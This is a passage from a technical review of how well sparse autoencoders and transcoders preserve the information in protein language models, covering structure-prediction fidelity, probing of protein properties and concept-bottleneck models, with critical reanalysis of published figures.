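In a hypothetical example, the original model has a cross-entropy loss of 2.0 nats and the model with reconstructed activations has a loss of 2.2, so $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ is 0.2. A loss of 2.0 nats is equivalent to an even choice among $e^{2.0} \approx 7.4$ amino acids, and the substitution raises that number to 9.0. If zeroing the layer gives a loss of 6.0 nats, the SAE has recovered $(6.0 - 2.2)/(6.0 - 2.0) = 95\%$ of the loss.

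The percentage is high mainly because the zeroed model is so bad. At 6.0 nats the correct amino acid typically gets a probability of about 0.25%, a twentieth of what an even guess would give it. The later layers never received all-zero activations during training, and they can respond with confident wrong predictions. Measured against a stronger reference, the same SAE scores lower:

| Reference | Loss of the reference (nats) | Loss recovered |
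|---|---|---|
| Layer set to zero | 6.0 | 95% |
| Even guess among 20 amino acids | 3.0 | 80% |
| Guess from overall amino-acid frequencies | 2.9 | 78% |
| A much smaller language model | 2.3 | 33% |

In every row $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ is 0.2, so a percentage is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the losses behind it.

### Predicting structures from one sparse layer

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan and colleagues ran replacement tests on the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, both as a language model and as the source of activations for the structure predictor ESMFold. They compared TopK, L1-penalized, and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE divides its dictionary into nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the activations using only its own features, which pushes broad patterns into the smallest group.

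The language-model test replaced layer 18 with sparse reconstructions on 10,000 held-out sequences. With fewer than 10 active features, all three designs raised the cross-entropy by about 2.5 to 3.0. If the unit is nats, as is usual, this erases all or nearly all of the model's advantage over uniform guessing. With more than 100 active features, the increase approached zero for the TopK and Matryoshka designs, while the L1 design did worse.

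ESMFold reads activations from every layer of ESM-2, so replacing one layer's activations would leave plenty of information intact in the others. For the structure test, Parsan and colleagues therefore removed the activations from every layer except the last, layer 36, and compared that layer's original activations with the SAE's reconstruction. ESMFold still received the amino-acid sequence.

The test proteins came from CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest in which groups predict structures before the experimental answers are public. Of 34 targets, the researchers dropped those longer than 700 amino acids and those that ESMFold had predicted with an error of more than 10 ångströms (Å), which left 17. The error is the root-mean-square distance (RMSD) between matching backbone atoms after superimposing the two structures.

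| Structures compared | RMSD (Å) |
|---|---|
| Experiment and ESMFold with all layers | 3.1 ± 2.5 |
| Experiment and ESMFold with all language-model activations removed | 15.1 ± 5.9 |
| Experiment and ESMFold with only layer 36 | 2.9 ± 2.1 |
| Experiment and ESMFold with the SAE reconstruction of layer 36 | 3.2 ± 2.6 |
| ESMFold with only layer 36 and ESMFold with its SAE reconstruction | 3.1 ± 4.4 |

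The fair baseline for the SAE is the version of ESMFold with an average error of 2.9 Å, because it also lacks the other layers. Compared with that baseline, the SAE's reconstruction raises the average error by 0.3 Å, or about a tenth. If the ± figures are standard deviations across targets, each average has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.6 Å. The averages are therefore compatible with no loss and also with a loss larger than 0.3 Å. Both come from the same 17 proteins, so the differences for each protein would give a more precise estimate, but the paper reports only the averages. The SAE would score 97.5% on loss recovered, using the stripped model's 15.1 Å as the reference.

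The last row of the table compares the two predictions with each other. Two predictions that each differ from the true structure by 3 Å can be anywhere from 0 to 6 Å apart. These were 3.1 Å apart on average, about as far as either was from the experimental structure. Removing the other layers can't explain the gap, since both versions lack them. In the paper's appendix on the protein myoglobin, removing those layers also had an effect of only 0.191 Å.

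A spread of 4.4 Å around an average of 3.1 Å suggests that a few proteins changed a great deal. For instance, both figures would result if 14 proteins shifted by 1.1 Å and the other three by 12.4 Å. The paper treats the 3.1 Å average as confirmation that the SAE preserves structural information, but it supports a weaker conclusion, that average accuracy held up while some individual predictions probably did not. Using the features to explain why ESMFold folded a particular protein as it did requires the same prediction, not just one of similar quality.

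Dropping ESMFold's worst failures limits the result to proteins that the original model predicts reasonably well, and these may be easier to reconstruct. But the filter used only the original's errors, so it may also have favored the original in the comparison.

Parsan and colleagues also varied the number of active features and found that 8 to 32 were enough to recover structure prediction reasonably well. The language-model test had failed badly at the lower end of that range. The tests used different layers, so they aren't directly comparable. One plausible reason for the contrast is that cross-entropy penalises each wrong amino acid separately, whereas a fold depends on the whole chain, and errors at single positions may partly cancel.

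Another test, on 50 proteins, checked whether the reconstruction preserves relationships between positions. The test changes each amino acid in turn and records how much the model's predictions at other positions change. Pairs of positions with a strong effect are likely to touch in the folded protein. With the reconstruction, the precision of the predicted long-range contacts stayed close to the original model's. Precision was higher for the 3-billion-parameter model than for the 8-million-parameter one.

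Newer structure predictors are harder to test in this way. Boltz-2 keeps a vector for every pair of positions as well as one for each position. Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, explain that a separate sparse code for each pair would grow with the square of the protein's length. They give each position $i$ one sparse code $h_i$ and reconstruct the pair vector as a sum:

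$$\hat{z}_{ij} = D^{\mathrm{row}} h_i + D^{\mathrm{col}} h_j + b$$

Whatever the value of $k$, this form forces $\hat{z}_{13} + \hat{z}_{24}$ to equal $\hat{z}_{14} + \hat{z}_{23}$, so it can't represent everything about a pair. Suppose one entry of the pair vector is 1 for positions that touch and 0 otherwise, and that position 1 touches only 3 while 2 touches only 4. In that entry, the first sum should be 2 and the second 0. The reconstruction can represent that all four positions take part in contacts, but not which positions touch each other. That may be enough for some predictions. A linear model on 291 of the 16,384 features explained 53% of the variance in Boltz-2's own estimates of how tightly proteins bind small molecules.

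### The effects of k, dictionary size and layer

Biohub has published 90 SAEs for its ESMC models that would allow a systematic study of fidelity. For one layer in each of the three model sizes, it trained an SAE at every combination of six values of $k$, from 16 to 512, and five dictionary sizes, from 8,192 to 131,072. Biohub's overview of these SAEs lists no replacement scores.

Raising $k$ adds far more capacity than enlarging the dictionary, so replacement fidelity should depend mainly on $k$, unless a small dictionary lacks features that the later layers need. The language-model results from ESM-2 fit the expectation about $k$, since raising it reduced the damage from nearly total to negligible with the dictionary size fixed at 20,480.

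Fidelity also depends on which activations the SAE replaces. In a transformer, the design behind all these language models, each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the hidden state. Biohub offers SAEs for the hidden state and for the MLP output at every layer. Replacing the hidden state passes everything the model has computed so far through the SAE's bottleneck, while replacing an MLP output affects only what that step adds. Zeroing an MLP output also does less damage than zeroing the hidden state, so an MLP SAE may have a small $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ but only a modest loss recovered.

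An error in an early layer passes through more later layers, where it can grow or be corrected. Biohub placed its 90 SAEs about three quarters of the way through each model, at layer 60 of 80 in the largest. It chose this depth because the dense representations there tend to be the most useful across downstream tasks, not because of reconstruction fidelity. ESMFold2, the structure predictor in Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, uses activations from the largest ESMC model, so researchers could repeat the ESMFold experiment with that model's SAEs and vary $k$ and dictionary size separately.

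The size of the language model also matters, at least for how well the features match known biological concepts. Using a test from *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024), Parsan and colleagues counted how many of 476 annotated concepts had a closely matching feature. At the same dictionary size and $k$, SAEs on the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 matched 233 concepts, while those on the 8-million-parameter version matched 72 or 95, depending on the design.

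### Replacing several layers at once

An SAE rewrites what a layer contains, but it doesn't imitate the computation that takes the model from one layer to the next. A transcoder does. It reads the input to an MLP, turns it into a few active features and predicts the MLP's output from them. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, replaced all six MLPs of the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 in a system they call ProtoMech. Their transcoders are cross-layer, meaning that the features $a^{\ell'}$ found at one layer help to predict the MLP outputs of all later layers:

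$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} + b^{\ell}$$

Each layer has 3,200 features, of which 16 can be active for each amino acid, so at most 96 features describe an amino acid across the model. Because of the extra connections, the six layers need 21 decoder matrices instead of six, and the transcoders have about 28 million parameters, 3.5 times as many as the model they approximate.

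Tsui and colleagues measured how much predictive information the reconstruction preserves by training predictors on the original model's final MLP output, then testing them on the reconstructed output without retraining. One task was to recognise members of a protein family, scored by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The other was to predict the function of protein variants in 12 deep mutational scans, experiments that each measure the function of thousands of variants of one protein. It was scored by the rank correlation between predicted and measured function.

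*Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* (Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, applied the method to a 112-million-parameter version of ProGen3, which generates new protein sequences. The transcoders allow 64 active features in each of 10 layers, the smallest number that gave a decent reconstruction, but the average error was still a quarter of the variance. The follow-up tested how well variants in eight mutational scans could be ranked without labels, using only the probability the model assigns to each variant. It also had the sparse model continue or fill in protein sequences and used the original model to score how improbable the results were. Both studies trained ordinary per-layer transcoders for comparison.

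| Test | Original | Cross-layer transcoders | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, protein families (F1) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| ESM-2, variant function with labels (rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| ProGen3, variant function without labels (rank correlation) | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| ProGen3, continued sequences (nats, lower is better) | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.57 |
| ProGen3, filled-in sequences (nats, lower is better) | 2.91 | 2.89 | 2.87 |

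The ProtoMech paper reports its two results as 89% and 82% of the original performance. These are plain ratios of scores, so their baseline is an F1 of zero. But the classification data contained four non-members for every member, so a classifier that always answers "yes" would get an F1 of 0.33. Measured from that baseline, the cross-layer transcoders keep about 83% of the original model's advantage on protein families, and the per-layer ones keep about 28%.

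The ProGen3 study reports a recovery of about 60% for continued sequences, but it uses yet another definition of recovery, the ratio of likelihoods $e^{2.00 - 2.50} \approx 0.61$. Measured against the zeroed reference of 6.0 nats from the invented example above, the same half-nat increase in loss would count as 87.5% recovered.

The sparse version of ProGen3 ranked variants almost as well as the original, although the sequences it generated were considerably less probable. A ranking depends only on differences between variants of the same protein, so an error that lowers the probability of all of them equally does not change the ranking. The original's correlation was also already low, at 0.29. Filling in sequences is a more extreme case, because the original model does poorly at this task and replacing its MLPs made no measurable difference.

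Each task needs only a small part of the dictionary. Tsui and colleagues ranked ProtoMech's features by influence on each prediction and added them in batches until the score reached 70% of the original model's. On average, 150 of the 19,200 features gave an F1 of 0.73 on protein families, and 167 gave a correlation of 0.38 on the mutational scans, only 0.03 below the correlation with all the features.

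Sometimes the sparse version did better than the original. In families where the original's F1 was below 0.5, the original averaged 0.39 and the selected features averaged 0.43. On mutational scans where the original's correlation was below 0.2, 37% of the feature sets beat it, although the original was still better on average. Tsui and colleagues suggest that the sparse features filter out noise. But looking only at cases where the original scored low could produce the same pattern. Some of those low scores are bad luck on a small test set, and the family comparison included families of every size. A second model with partly independent errors would tend to score higher on those families. Sparse probes can also benefit from lower estimation error, but that can't explain the gain here because the predictors were trained on the dense activations and stayed fixed.

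All these figures come from a hybrid model. Both studies kept the original model's attention outputs, which are computed from dense activations, at every layer. Sparse features still have to produce the final MLP output, but the features in later layers use information that never passed through the earlier sparse layers.

Attention can contribute a great deal to a protein model's predictions. In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied how the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 predicts methionine, the amino acid that typically begins a protein, when the first position is hidden. Removing the last layer's attention output at that position broke the prediction in 91% of sequences, while removing any single MLP there did not cause widespread failure. MLPs in layers 1, 2 and 4 became necessary only when the researchers removed components at every position. A hybrid that keeps the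 original model's attention therefore gets much of this prediction from that attention, not from the sparse reconstruction.

Tsui and colleagues also tried a full replacement, in which the attention steps use the sparse reconstructions. Errors then accumulate from layer to layer, and both studies report a substantial drop in performance. The scores in the table are therefore better than either model would achieve if it ran on sparse features throughout.

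## Predicting protein properties from sparse features

Probing is an easier test of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) than replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, because the sparse code only has to preserve information about one property. With a few hundred labels or fewer, probes on sparse features have usually matched or slightly outperformed probes on dense activations. The clearest loss of accuracy comes from a study with tens of thousands of training proteins.

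### From one code per amino acid to one vector per protein

A sparse probe is built like a dense one, except that the SAE first encodes the activations at each position. The researcher then averages the resulting features over positions (mean pooling) and fits a ridge or logistic regression, usually using a validation set to choose the penalty strength.

Pooling removes most of the sparsity. If each amino acid activated a random 128 of 4,096 features (about 3%), a protein of 100 amino acids would have a non-zero average for about 96% of the features. Real features recur along a protein, so the true share is lower, but the pooled vector is still far denser than the vector at any one position. Because so many pooled features are non-zero, a biologist has to look for large weights in the probe to interpret a prediction.

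Pooling also changes what information is available to the two probes. The rule that a sparse code can't hold more information than the activations behind it applies at each position but not to the pooled vectors, because the encoder's non-linear step comes before the averaging. In the earlier example, one activation equals $f_1 - f_2$, the difference between two features. Suppose one protein has $f_1$ at position 3 and $f_2$ at position 9, with equal strength, and another has neither feature anywhere. The dense average is zero for both, so no predictor can use it to tell them apart. An SAE that splits the activation into two features gives the first protein two positive averages and the second protein two zeros. Real activations have hundreds of directions, so their averages lose less information than this, but a sparse probe can still outperform a dense one because pooling removed information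 from the dense activations.

Both averages discard the order of the amino acids. A feature contributes the same amount whether it is active at position 10 or position 90, which matters a great deal when comparing variants of a single protein.

A wide code seems a poor choice when labels are scarce, since the probe has 4,096 weights to fit instead of 1,280. For ridge regression, the number of weights matters less than one might think. Let the rows of $\bar{Z}$ be the pooled vectors of $N$ training proteins and let $y$ be their labels, both centred so that the intercept drops out. The prediction for a new protein with pooled vector $\bar{z}$ is

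$$\hat{y}(\bar{z}) = \bar{z}^\top \bar{Z}^\top \big(\bar{Z}\bar{Z}^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} y$$

The predictions depend on the vectors only through their inner products with one another, so with 24 labels, the matrix to invert is 24 by 24 at either width. The encoder changes the predictions by changing which proteins count as similar, which can make them more or less accurate. In principle, it could improve accuracy even if no feature had a biological meaning, because random weights followed by a TopK step also produce a wide, non-linear code.

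### Probes with 8 to 384 labels

Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, compared sparse and dense probes using only as many labels as a small laboratory could collect. They used six deep mutational scans of five proteins: green fluorescent protein, an antibody-binding domain of protein G (two scans), one domain from each of the human proteins PSD95 and GRB2, and the bacterial antitoxin ParD3. For each scan, they tuned the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 on up to 1,000 natural relatives of the protein. They then trained an SAE with 4,096 features and $k = 128$ on layer 24 of the tuned model.

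Ridge probes learned from 8, 24, 96 or 384 labelled variants. Besides the sparse features and the dense activations of layer 24, Tsui and colleagues tested the model's logits, which are its raw scores for each possible amino acid. They repeated every experiment nine times and scored it by rank correlation with the measured function. Five ways of choosing the test variants made the task progressively less like the training data:

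- **Random:** the test variants are a random tenth of the scan.
- **Mutation:** the test variants contain specific substitutions that are absent from training.
- **Position:** the test variants have changes at positions that never vary in training.
- **Regime:** the probe learns from variants with few mutations and predicts variants with more.
- **Score:** the probe learns from variants that work worse than the natural protein and predicts those that work better.

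The paper reports that sparse features won 58% of all comparisons and 67% of those with random splits. A win meant doing at least as well as both the dense layer and the logits. The sparse features came first alone in 13 of the 24 random-split comparisons and tied for first in three, and the 67% counts both. The dense layer alone is the better baseline for measuring any accuracy lost to the bottleneck. In the published scores for all five tasks, the sparse features beat the dense layer 76 times, tied 13 times and lost 31 times.

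Most of these differences are small. The table gives some of the random-split results, with the standard deviation over the nine runs.

| Protein and number of labels | Sparse features | Dense layer | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein, 24 | 0.38 ± 0.12 | 0.26 ± 0.10 | 0.43 ± 0.03 |
| Fluorescent protein, 384 | 0.67 ± 0.01 | 0.61 ± 0.01 | 0.57 ± 0.03 |
| Protein G (larger scan), 96 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 0.42 ± 0.02 |
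| PSD95, 24 | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.05 | 0.28 ± 0.10 |
| GRB2, 384 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.02 |
| Protein G (smaller scan), 24 | 0.15 ± 0.14 | 0.17 ± 0.14 | 0.14 ± 0.11 |
| Antitoxin, 384 | 0.68 ± 0.02 | 0.70 ± 0.01 | 0.67 ± 0.02 |

The average of nine runs has a standard error of about a third of the standard deviation. By this rough measure, the sparse features' lead of 0.12 on fluorescent protein with 24 labels is a little over two standard errors. Their loss of 0.02 on the antitoxin with 384 labels is slightly more certain, because the runs varied so little. Their lead of 0.06 on fluorescent protein with 384 labels is far beyond chance variation between runs. Part of the spread at low label counts probably comes from tuning, because Tsui and colleagues chose the ridge penalty on a tenth of the labels in most tasks, which is only two or three variants when there are 24.

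The fluorescent-protein results also show the trade-off between estimation error and approximation error. A pooled vector of logits, which has only a few dozen entries, beat both the sparse features and the dense layer with 24 labels but did worse than both with 384.

Tsui and colleagues argue that the sparse features succeed because a few of them carry the relevant biology, so the probe overfits less. As evidence, they report that the largest 5% of the sparse probe's weights account for about 37% of the variance of the weights, compared with about 27% for the dense probe. But if the weights followed a normal distribution, the largest 5% would account for 28%. The dense probe's weights therefore look no more concentrated than normally distributed weights, and the sparse probe's are only moderately concentrated. The sparse probe's top 5% also includes about 205 features, and the remaining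 features account for nearly two thirds of the variance. Ng's result on learning from few relevant inputs can't explain the gain either, since these are ridge probes. A more likely explanation is that the sparse features change how similar the variants are to each other, including through the effect of encoding before pooling.

Every method did poorly on the score task. On fluorescent protein, no probe exceeded a correlation of 0.06 at any label count. Tsui and colleagues conclude that an SAE can only reorganise what the language model already represents, so it can't make a prediction accurate when the model has little signal for it. On the antitoxin with 384 labels, where there was some signal, the sparse features did clearly worse than the dense layer (0.27 against 0.37).

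A small positive correlation in this study may stand for a negative one, because the paper prints absolute values. Under position splits, the sparse probe for the antitoxin scored 0.06 ± 0.50 with 96 labels. Numbers between 0 and 1 that average 0.06 can't vary that much, so the researchers must have averaged positive and negative correlations before removing the sign.

In the same paper, Tsui and colleagues used the 24-label probes to design new variants, and the sparse method produced the best or joint-best variant for all six scans. This comparison is weaker evidence about the features, because the search methods also differed. For the sparse method, they amplified individual features and used ESM-2 to generate mutations. With the dense probe, they used simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps the promising ones. For one protein G scan, they could look up the measured function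 of every design. The best sparse design scored 3.89 and the best dense design 1.69. Random mutation reached 3.61, so the dense search evidently did badly there for reasons beyond a lack of sparsity.

### Stability, location and local structure

Many practical tasks compare unrelated proteins rather than variants of one protein, which differ at only a few positions. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues trained SAEs on one million varied sequences and fitted linear or logistic regression probes to several layers of the same 650-million-parameter ESM-2, setting the penalty strength separately for each probe. They plot the sparse and dense scores side by side for each layer but don't print the values. They describe the comparison as follows.

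| Property | Data | Measure | Sparse probe relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting temperature | 48,000 proteins from 13 species | Rank correlation | Similar |
| Location in the cell | Proteins from organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Accuracy | Similar |
| Production in hamster cells | 2,165 secreted human proteins | Accuracy | Similar |
| Local structure | A label for each amino acid | Accuracy | Higher in most layers |

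"Similar" leaves room for small differences in either direction, but it rules out a large loss on any of the four properties.

The probe's weights suggest why the loss was small for heat stability, even though a property with many weak causes should be hard for a sparse code to capture. In the middle layers, the most influential features mostly recognised single amino acids. At layer 24, features for arginine, tyrosine and leucine raised the predicted melting temperature, and features for glutamine, aspartic acid and threonine lowered it. Averaging such features over a protein measures its amino-acid composition, which both kinds of probe can do well. The result is therefore weak evidence that sparse features preserve the subtle interactions that stabilise a fold. A probe trained only on the 20 amino-acid frequencies would show how much of the score can be achieved without a language model.

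A protein's location in the cell often depends on a short signal in its sequence, and the sparse probe found several known signals. One influential feature was active where the cell cuts off the signal peptide that directs a protein to the outside. Another responded to a two-part signal for entry into the nucleus, even though the stretch between the two parts varies in length. Properties like location suit a sparse code because a few strong features largely determine the answer.

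Local structure means whether an amino acid sits in a helix, a strand or neither. The sparse probe had a consistent lead only on this task, which was also the only one without pooling, so pooling can't explain the lead. A shortage of labels is also an unlikely cause, since each protein has one label per amino acid. The encoder's non-linear step is a more likely cause. Adams and colleagues found several features for particular parts or kinds of helix, such as the start of a helix or a buried helix, and a linear probe can add these together to cover helices in general.

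Murakami and colleagues also found no loss in predicting melting temperature for nanobodies, but their SAE had an advantage that those in the other studies lacked. They first tuned ESM-2 on the measured melting temperatures, then trained the SAE on the tuned model's final layer using 100,000 nanobody sequences. The SAE never received the temperatures directly. But tuning on a property tends to make it prominent in the activations, and an SAE trained for good reconstruction is likely to keep whatever is prominent. The same SAE design might lose more accuracy on an untuned model.

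### When ordinary sparse features fall well behind

In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) found a much larger loss of accuracy. They used the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 to predict terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions with thousands of terms in each of its three branches. The training sets contained tens of thousands of proteins. The table shows averages over the three branches.

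| Input to the probe | Fmax | Area under precision–recall curve | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.444 | 0.379 | 0.565 |
| Dense activations | 0.537 | 0.522 | 0.751 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 0.487 | 0.797 |

Fmax is the best balance of precision and recall across all decision thresholds. The TopK SAE, an ordinary design that uses no biological labels, had an Fmax about a sixth lower than the dense probe's, and its area under the precision–recall curve was more than a quarter lower. Two older SAE designs did even worse. AUC is the chance that a protein with a given function ranks above one without it, so random ranking scores 0.5. The AUC column is less trustworthy because another method in the comparison scored 0.329, well below chance.

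Predicting thousands of specific functions is a hard test for a sparse code trained only to reconstruct activations. A feature for a rare function improves the reconstruction of very few proteins, so training is unlikely to allocate capacity to it. The large number of training proteins also lowers the dense probe's estimation error, so a sparse code has less error to reduce.

ProtSAE addresses this problem by adding supervision. It reserves some features for named Gene Ontology terms and trains those features' directions to predict the terms. Training also uses the ontology's logical relations, such as one term being a special case of another. The remaining, unnamed features handle the rest of the reconstruction. Liu and colleagues varied the number of active features from 50 to 1,000, and ProtSAE had a higher AUC than the other SAEs throughout, with comparable reconstruction.

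ProtSAE's good scores are weaker evidence for sparsity than they appear. In the published algorithm, the TopK limit applies only to the unnamed features. Each named feature is computed linearly from the dense activations, with a boost if the algorithm predicts that its term is present. Training fits these features to the same kind of labels that the probe later predicts, so the named part of the code resembles a dense linear probe and, unsurprisingly, performs about as well as one. ProtSAE does show that supervision can recover most of the lost accuracy while keeping a unit for each named function.

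One of the paper's control experiments supports the idea that reconstruction and prediction trade off against each other. ProtSAE normally prevents the reconstruction loss from altering the directions that predict the terms. When Liu and colleagues removed this constraint, reconstruction improved slightly and AUC fell sharply.

### Results without a dense baseline

In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 161 classes of chemical reaction a microbial enzyme catalyzes. They used the SAE with 16,384 features and $k = 64$ at layer 60 of the largest ESMC model. They trained on 3,894 proteins and tested on 974.

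Hu and colleagues took the unusual step of making the pooled vector sparse again. After averaging over positions, they kept each protein's 64 strongest features and recorded only their presence. They compared this binary code with the full averages, with a probe on short sequence fragments, and with BLASTp, a standard tool that finds the most similar known protein and copies its label.

| Method | Correct first choice |
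|---|---|
| Fragments of three amino acids | 57.3% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% |
| 64 binary features | 78.9% |
| Average feature activations | 83.4% |
| Binary features and averages together | 85.6% |

The binary code and BLASTp differ by 16 proteins out of 974, which could be due to chance. The binary code and the full averages differ by 44 proteins. This is the study's closest measurement of how much accuracy is lost to sparsity, although the binary code discards the activation strengths as well as most of the features. Adding the binary code to the averages raised accuracy by another 2.2 points, even though the code contains no information that the averages lack. A linear probe can't apply the cut-off at 64 features, so supplying the result may have made existing information easier to use.

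BLASTp found no match for 123 test proteins, and the study counted these as errors. On the other 851, it was right 92% of the time. For the unmatched proteins, the top five predictions from the binary features included the right class in 62.1% of cases. This suggests that biologists could use BLASTp when it finds a match and the binary features when it doesn't.

The paper also breaks down its results by similarity to the training proteins, but these figures conflict with the overall score. It reports that the binary features reach a top-five accuracy of 65.6% on a group that makes up 61% of the test set. Even if they were right on every other protein, their overall accuracy would be only 79%, but the paper reports 88.5%. The breakdown therefore doesn't reliably show how the features perform on unfamiliar proteins.

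Hu and colleagues write that sparse representations "can match or exceed dense embeddings", but they did not fit a probe to the dense activations of ESMC. Their results show that the sparse features are useful for classifying enzymes, but a dense probe on the same layer might have scored lower than 85.6% or several points higher.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*, a 2026 workshop paper, uses neither pooling nor labels from mutational scans. It matches SAE features to known annotations, such as the site where a kinase binds ATP, the cell's energy carrier. It then counts the positions at which a mutation lowers such a feature below its level in the natural protein. The more positions a mutation affected in this way, the greater the loss of function in the scans. In five scans of kinases, these drops were concentrated in a region that the enzymes are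 known to need. The abstract gives no accuracy score or comparison with the dense activations from which the features are derived, so the finding supports the features' biological meaning but does not show whether they predict better or worse than those activations.

### Matched comparisons and the number of labels

Only three of these studies compared sparse features with activations from the same model using the same kind of probe, without tuning the model on the labels. Tsui and colleagues found that sparse features gave a small average gain, Adams and colleagues found roughly equal performance with one gain, and Liu and colleagues found a substantial loss with ordinary SAEs.

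Even these baselines could be stronger. An SAE learns from unlabelled proteins before the probe is trained on labels, and in the study of mutational scans those proteins were relatives of the one being tested. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, would let the dense baseline learn from the same unlabelled proteins. A wide code with random weights would test whether width and non-linearity are enough to match the SAE. None of the three studies reports either control. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which covers 113 probing datasets from language models, stresses the need for rigorous baselines.

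The scores from the six mutational scans provide a first check of whether the advantage of sparse features shrinks with more labels. Each entry below is the sparse probe's average correlation minus the dense probe's.

| Test variants | 8 labels | 24 labels | 96 labels | 384 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| New mutations | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| New positions | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
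| More mutations | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Higher scores | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| All five | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

With random splits, the gain nearly disappears at 384 labels, and the remainder comes from the fluorescent protein scan. Across the other five scans, the sparse and dense probes perform equally well on average. A gain from lower estimation error would produce this pattern.

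The other tasks don't follow this pattern. For new mutations, the gain is as large at 384 labels as at 96, and for new positions it is largest at 384. More labels from the same positions may do little to help a dense probe at positions absent from its training data, while a feature that recurs across positions could still help there. But the +0.08 gain depends heavily on the antitoxin and falls to about +0.05 without it. The antitoxin's correlations varied by more than 0.3 between runs and may be missing their signs.

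The comparison also stops at 384 labels, far fewer than the 1,280 dense activations, so the dense probe is still short of data at the end of the range. With tens of thousands of proteins, sparse features match dense ones for melting temperature and do worse for Gene Ontology terms, but those results come from different properties, models and SAEs, so they can't simply be treated as a continuation of this curve. The fluorescent-protein scan has 51,714 variants, enough to extend the same experiment to many thousands of labels and test whether the dense probe overtakes the sparse one.

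## Layers of named concepts and the information that passes around them

ProtSAE trained some of its features to predict known functions, which recovered most of the accuracy that an ordinary sparse autoencoder loses. A concept bottleneck trains every unit of a layer to predict a named concept. The effect on accuracy depends on how fully those concepts determine the answer and on how much other information reaches the output. That information can travel inside the concept units themselves (leakage) or through a side channel that the designers add deliberately.

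### Three ways to train a concept layer

Training requires examples with an input $x$, concept labels $c$ and an answer $y$. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes. The independent scheme fits the concept predictor $g$ and the answer predictor $f$ separately:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big)$$

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ learns from the true concepts, although at test time it receives $\hat{g}(x)$, mistakes included. The sequential scheme trains $\hat{g}$ in the same way but then fits $f$ to its output:

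$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

This lets $f$ give little weight to a concept that $\hat{g}$ predicts badly. The joint scheme trains both parts at once by minimising the answer loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, it becomes the standard model, which ignores the concept labels, and as $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the sequential scheme. In between, the answer loss can also change $g$, so a unit may match its concept less closely if that makes the answers more accurate.

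The table shows the errors on knee x-rays and bird photographs, with two standard deviations over random seeds. The x-ray error is the root-mean-square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | X-ray error | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 24.0% ± 1.2 |
| Sequential | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 24.3% ± 0.6 |
| Joint | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 19.9% ± 0.6 |
| Standard | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 17.5% ± 0.8 |
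| Multitask | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 16.2% ± 0.2 |

The multitask model learns to predict the concepts as a side task, but its answer doesn't have to pass through them. It is a more demanding baseline than the standard model because it is trained on the same labels as the concept models. On x-rays, the joint model leads the standard model by 0.023 but the multitask model by only 0.007, which is within the variation between runs. Most of its lead over the standard model therefore seems to come from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck. On birds, the joint model trails the standard model by 2.4 percentage points and the multitask model by 3.7.

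### Why birds cost more than knees

Radiologists use the ten x-ray findings to assign the severity grade, so a model that predicts the findings well has nearly all the information it needs to predict the grade. The bird task has 200 possible species and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as black wings. The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label, even in photographs where the wings are out of sight. The sequential model got 3.4% of attributes wrong, or nearly four per photograph, and a few errors may be enough to confuse two similar species.

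On x-rays, the sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the standard model, but it used more labels. Each image has ten concept labels besides its grade, so a quarter of the images carries 2.75 times as many labels as the standard model uses on the full set. This trade makes sense when examples are expensive to collect and cheap to annotate. On birds, the standard and joint models were more accurate than the other two at every amount of data, and the joint model was slightly ahead when data were scarce.

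Koh and colleagues also analysed a linear case with $d$ inputs and $k$ concepts, where $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ are the noise variances of the concepts and the answer. As the number of examples grows, the excess errors of the two models satisfy

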